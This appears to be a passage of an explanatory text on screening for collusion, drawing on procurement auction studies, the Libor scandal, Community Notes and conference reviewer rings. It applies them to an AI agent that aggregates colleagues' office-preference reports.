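Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose behaviour was inconsistent with competition. Those firms won about 37% of the projects, though they didn't necessarily rig every one.

An AI agent can't copy this method by asking everyone to report again after a close decision. Honest people who still want the same thing will give the same answer, so stable reports aren't evidence of collusion.

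Near-ties can also show how a cartel divides up the work. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes Ohio auctions in which dairies bid to supply schools with milk. Around Cincinnati in the 1980s, dairies had agreed that each would keep the school districts it already served. Roughly three-quarters or more of the narrow winners there were existing suppliers, compared with about a fifth of the narrow losers. Outside the Cincinnati area, existing suppliers also won more often overall, perhaps because they were closer to the schools, but narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally likely to be existing suppliers.

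Firms that take turns leave the opposite pattern, because the narrow winner tends to have won less work recently than the narrow loser. Chassang, Kawai and their co-authors found this in Japanese public works auctions by counting the projects each firm had won in the previous 90 days. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, in *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, made the same comparison in Indonesia, Georgia, Mongolia, Malta and California. They found signs of turn-taking in Indonesia and estimated that at least about 5% of electronic auctions there weren't competitive.

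Turn-taking alone is weak evidence of collusion. A construction firm that has just won several contracts may be too busy to bid low on the next one, which is why these researchers look only at near-ties. In the office, quotas can also produce turn-taking. If Ben uses many of his strong reports in spring, he has fewer left for summer, so Carla will win more often in summer even if they have no deal. Looking only at near-ties helps less here, because each person has only four possible reports. A tiny difference between bids can be due to chance, but the difference between a weak preference and a strong one is real.

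### Near-misses that never happen

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid in Japanese procurement data (*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*). This is suspicious because it means that winners could have charged more and still won. Suppose a firm bids on 100 contracts and wins 20, and would have won the same 20 if each of its bids had been 2% higher. It gave up that extra 2% in revenue without winning any more contracts. A competing firm wouldn't keep doing that, whatever it knew about its rivals. In a cartel, though, the designated losers may bid well above the chosen winner to make sure that it wins.

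The resulting test estimates how many contracts a firm would have lost if it had raised all its bids slightly. If it would have lost clearly less than 1% of its contracts by bidding 1% more, it was bidding too low to be competing. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme versions of the pattern are inconsistent with competition under any assumption about what firms know. The gaps were also more common where winning bids were high. In industries that the authorities investigated for bid-rigging, they were more common before the investigation than after it.

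In the office example, the equivalent of a missing near-miss is a missing tie. If Anna, Ben and Carla all report honestly, their reports add up to zero in about 9% of weeks, and the AI agent has to toss a coin. If Ben and Carla take turns reporting "strong" for the same option, Anna can never force a tie. If all three were honest, the chance of a whole year without a tie would be about six in a thousand, so Anna could become suspicious even if the agent published only the weekly totals.

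This works only against one kind of collusion. If Ben and Carla file identical reports instead, ties occur in 12.5% of weeks, more often than among honest colleagues.

### Libor

The best-known case of people coordinating reports to an averaging rule involved Libor, an interest rate that lenders used for decades to set payments on loans and other contracts. Every working day, a panel of large banks reported the rate at which each thought it could borrow from other banks. With 16 banks on the panel, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. This was meant to stop any one bank from moving the rate with an extreme report.

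Suppose the honest reports run from 5.01% to 5.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The plain average and the trimmed average are then both 5.085%. The table shows how far each average falls if banks with true rates between 5.09% and 5.12% report lower rates.

| Misreport | Fall in the plain average, in percentage points | Fall in the trimmed average, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The bank at 5.10% reports 4.50% | 0.038 | 0.008 |
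| The bank at 5.10% reports 5.00% | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| All four banks report 4.50% | 0.151 | 0.040 |
| All four banks report 5.00% | 0.026 | 0.040 |

Trimming works well against large lies, but when the lies are small, the trimmed average falls further than the plain one. A low report can reduce the average even when it is trimmed, because it takes one of the four places at the bottom and pushes another bank's low figure into the eight that count. Someone who pays interest on $10 billion saves $1 million over three months if the average falls by 0.04 percentage points.

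Some traders asked the colleagues who filed their bank's report to raise or lower the figure to make their own trades more profitable, and some made similar arrangements with traders at other banks. During the financial crisis, banks also reported rates that were too low in order to look healthier than they were.

In 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the banks' reports with the cost of insuring against each bank's default and found that some banks were reporting suspiciously low rates. Comparing the banks only with each other would have been a weak test, because honest banks faced the same market and reported nearly the same rates. Investigators later obtained emails and chat messages in which traders asked for particular figures, and Barclays became the first bank to settle, in 2012.

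Even with the messages, it was hard to decide what counted as a false report. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, one of them in a Libor case, because the trial judges had wrongly told the juries that, as a matter of law, a rate influenced by trading interests could not be an honest one. A bank could often defend a range of rates, and someone asked how strongly they prefer video may also have more than one honest answer.

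### Coordinated ratings and reviews

Community Notes, on the social network X, is designed to make coordinated ratings ineffective rather than to find the people behind them. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. The algorithm estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's general generosity, the views the rater shares with the note, and the note itself. X shows a note to everyone only if the note's own contribution is high enough. This usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree, so a thousand like-minded accounts achieve little by rating a note the same way.

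A coalition could get around this by posing as two opposing camps for a few months. Its members would disagree about ordinary notes and then agree about the one they wanted to promote, which the algorithm would count as approval from both sides. A screen for accounts with similar histories would miss them, because they would have made their histories as different as possible. Rating the same few notes within minutes of each other might still expose them. But an obviously correct note also attracts quick approval from both sides, so somebody may have to check the note itself.

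Reviewers at large computer science conferences can form rings too. Conferences often let reviewers bid for papers by saying which ones they would like to review. Members of a ring bid for each other's papers and then recommend accepting them. The organisers have a full record of the bids, but bids between ring members look much like bids between specialists in the same field. Suppose there are 5,000 papers and every reviewer bids for 50. If they choose at random, two reviewers with one paper each will bid for each other's about once in 10,000 cases. If both choose from the same 100 papers in their field, it happens a quarter of the time.

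A ring can also avoid direct exchanges. If A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's, and C reviews A's, no two members review each other. Organisers can limit the damage by assigning some papers at random, which doesn't require identifying the ring's members. An AI agent could likewise make its decisions partly random, although honest people would then get their preferred outcome less often.

### What colluders do when they learn about a screen

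Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, told firms bidding for Japanese government construction contracts that a screen had flagged them, then observed how they responded. Each firm submitted a price and a proposal, the ministry scored the proposal for quality, and the highest ratio of quality to price won. Under competition, narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. In a cartel, a firm with a weak proposal may have to bid a very low price when its turn to win comes, while designated losers with better proposals bid high prices.

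In auctions involving Nippo, a large paving company, companies that narrowly lost bid an estimated 3.7% more than the winner before an investigation into bid-rigging. Afterwards, the estimate was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The authorities prosecuted Nippo over contracts for a highway operator, not these ministry contracts, but news reports suggested that it might have colluded on both.

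Kawai and Nakabayashi applied two versions of the test to a little over 4,000 firms, and 1,143 failed at least one at the 5% level. About 15% of firms failed the version that compares prices. About 5% would fail by chance alone, so up to a third of those firms may have been innocent. The researchers then inspected each flagged firm's data by eye and kept the 240 clearest cases. They estimate that fewer than 2% of these were false alarms, if their judgement was at least as reliable as picking the most extreme test results.

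In February 2019, they wrote to 107 of the 240 firms. Each letter explained the test, showed the firm's own results and pointed out how much they resembled Nippo's. The other 133 received no letter.

| | Firms that received a letter | Firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price charged by narrow losers, before | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Extra price charged by narrow losers, after | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The first group now looked competitive, but its winning bids stayed at about 95% of the maximum price. Losing firms bid above the maximum more often than before, which made those bids invalid and removed them from the near-tie comparison. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably continued to collude and had learned to hide it. The evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. If the letters had had no effect, the two tests together would have given a result this extreme about 6% of the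 time.

Publicity may deter collusion better than a private warning. Kawai and Nakabayashi cite earlier studies in which dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and banks on the Libor panel changed their behaviour after newspapers reported suspicions. An AI agent that privately tells Ben and Carla why it suspects them might mainly teach them what to avoid.

### Screens that make a coalition stronger

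A screen can even help a coalition keep its members in line. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simple model in which several firms with no costs bid repeatedly for a contract. They all want a high price, but they are too impatient to resist undercutting each other, so the price falls to zero. Then a regulator announces that it will punish every firm if the winning price ever jumps suddenly, since such a jump may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed.

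The firms can now collude because the regulator's penalty gives them a threat they lacked before. If one firm undercuts the others, they respond with a price war, the price drops sharply and the regulator punishes everyone. If the penalty is high enough, no firm wants to undercut the others, so the price stays high.

The same thing could happen in the office. Without any screen, Ben keeps his voting pact with Carla only if he values a point next week at 8/9 or more of a point this week. Now suppose the AI agent takes one point from each of them the week after their voting pattern suddenly changes. If cheating ends the pact and triggers this penalty, Ben stays loyal even if he values a point next week at only 0.45 of a point this week. The penalty makes it easier to keep Carla loyal too.

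Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe tests". A firm that does what is best for it in each auction, given how the others bid, will almost certainly pass such a test once there is enough data, however the others behave. A firm that leaves the cartel can therefore protect itself by competing, and the others can't use the regulator to punish it. This is the same idea as a guaranteed payoff, except that the firm is guaranteed to avoid suspicion. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, safe tests neither make new forms of collusion possible nor do much harm to firms that compete.

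Some familiar screens don't meet this standard. In a test of exchangeability, two cartel members can respond to the same circumstances in opposite ways, so a third firm can't match both and fails whatever it does. A test for sudden price changes is unsafe because an honest firm may be caught up in someone else's price war. A test for conditional independence is safe as long as costs are unrelated after allowing for the known facts.

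If Carla sees Ben's reports before she files hers, she can copy them and make him look like a colluder to an AI agent that compares their reports. She can't do this if everyone reports in secret and their preferences are unrelated. People whose honest preferences move together can look like colluders whether or not reports are secret.

### How a known screen can still help

Colluders who know about a safe test will usually arrange to pass it, so it rarely catches anyone. It can still reduce collusion because passing may be expensive. In another example from Ortner and colleagues, two firms with identical costs would like to bid the maximum price every time. A test for too many nearly equal bids forces them to lower the winning price sometimes. This makes collusion less profitable, and it ends the cartel if the firms were only just patient enough to cooperate.

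A firm can also avoid that test by keeping its bid far from the others, but this creates the gaps that Chassang and colleagues found suspicious. Ortner and colleagues see signs of this in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009. Very few losing bids were close to the winning one, and very few winning bids were close to the maximum price. The cartel may have been trying to avoid attention, although Ortner and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and mention that a mediator helping the cartel coordinate its bids could also explain it.

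Using both tests restricts colluders more than using either alone, and a firm that competes still passes both. A regulator can also combine a safe test with an unsafe one by investigating only firms that fail both. An AI agent could likewise use a quick, crude check to decide where to look, as long as it acts only when a safe test gives the same result.

Ben and Carla could get past a test of how often their reports match by colluding less often or by taking turns. But colluding less often gains them less, and the agent can also check for turn-taking. How much such screens help depends on whether the remaining ways to collude gain them less, and nobody seems to have measured that for reports about preferences.

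### Why most flagged groups may be innocent

Suppose an AI company screens 1,000 groups that share an assistant for collusion, and 1% of them collude. The screen detects 95% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 colluding groups and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 16% of the flagged groups will have colluded.

The same screen would do much better in an industry where cartels are common. If a third of the groups colluded, about 90% of the groups it flagged would be guilty. Good results from Japanese construction therefore don't show that a screen would work in ordinary offices, where collusion may be much rarer.

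| Share of groups that collude | Honest groups wrongly flagged | Flagged groups that are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 33% | 5% | 90% |

Reducing false alarms is usually more useful than catching the last few colluders. If the company accepts a detection rate of 70% to get the false alarm rate down to 0.5%, about 59% of flagged groups will have colluded, compared with 16% before.

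A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of groups that are actually colluding from 16% among those that fail one test to about 78% among those that fail both, but only if the tests make independent mistakes, which they often won't. Living in the same village could lead two honest colleagues to match too often, report at the same time after sharing a train, and never oppose each other, which would look to the AI agent like three separate signs of collusion.

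### What an AI agent can find in its own log

The AI agent can run many screens for collusion without asking anyone for more information. It has every report, usually with the time it arrived, and a record of who has joined or left. If Carla goes on leave for two months, it can check whether Ben's reports change while she is away. Ruling out innocent explanations is harder because it often requires facts that aren't in the log.

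| Trace | What the agent needs to look for it | How honest people might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people's reports match or complement each other too often | Its own log | Shared holidays, deadlines or tastes |
| People take turns getting their way | Its own log | Quotas running out, or simple courtesy |
| Ties are missing | Weekly totals | A lasting majority for one option |
| Reports arrive together | Arrival times | A reminder that went to everyone |
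| One person's reports change when another leaves | Its own log and dates of membership | Extra work because a colleague is away |
| Reports don't follow a person's circumstances | Calendars, travel times and similar facts | Private reasons |
| Reports don't fit later behaviour | What people do after the decision | A change of plans |

*Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection*, by Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta (2021), shows how much easier it is to detect collusion when the designer knows what honest behaviour looks like. An operator pays two workers for their output at a rate that falls as their combined output rises, so they can gain by jointly holding back. The operator can't see effort but knows each worker's ability, so it can calculate the average output to expect from each if they don't collude. If both workers' averages over many rounds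 are too far from those expected, the operator changes the pay to penalise them.

If random variation in output has a range of 1 and the operator tolerates a difference of 0.1, the chance of wrongly flagging one honest worker is at most 3.7% after 200 rounds and 0.07% after 400. But this requires the operator to know each worker's true type. An AI agent in the same position would already know how often and how strongly Ben wants the office, so it would have much less need to ask him.

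Later behaviour can replace some of this missing knowledge. If the assistant chooses the office because Ben and Carla both reported a strong preference for it, and Carla then stays at home, her report becomes less believable. But once she knows that the agent checks, she can turn up anyway. That inconveniences her, so she gains less from a false report, much as the bandit apprentice's principals lose something by pulling the wrong arm. Checking also requires the agent to monitor where people go.

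### Acting on suspicion without accusing anyone

A flag is weak evidence, so the follow-up matters as much as the test. Chassang and Kawai explain that suspicious bids alone often don't justify legal action in the United States. Prosecutors get most of their usable evidence from cartel members who confess in return for leniency. An AI agent could offer similar leniency, for example by letting the first person who admits to a pact keep their full influence. However, two friends in an office have more reason than two firms to protect each other.

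The agent could also change the rules to make collusion harder for everyone. Some Japanese municipalities introduced minimum prices for contracts, which limit how far a cartel can push prices down to punish a firm that undercuts it. In auctions that were probably rigged, bids fell and more firms took part, even though a minimum price might be expected to make contracts more expensive. This is some of the only field evidence that limiting a coalition's ability to punish defectors weakens it.

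Uncertainty about the result can have a similar effect. When Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism began judging proposals on quality as well as price, winning prices fell, although Chassang and Kawai argue that scoring should raise prices among firms that compete. The quality scores were partly subjective, so a cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win. An AI agent could create similar doubt by hiding individual reports or tossing a coin in more of the close decisions, which would affect Ben and Carla's pact without anyone having to prove it exists.
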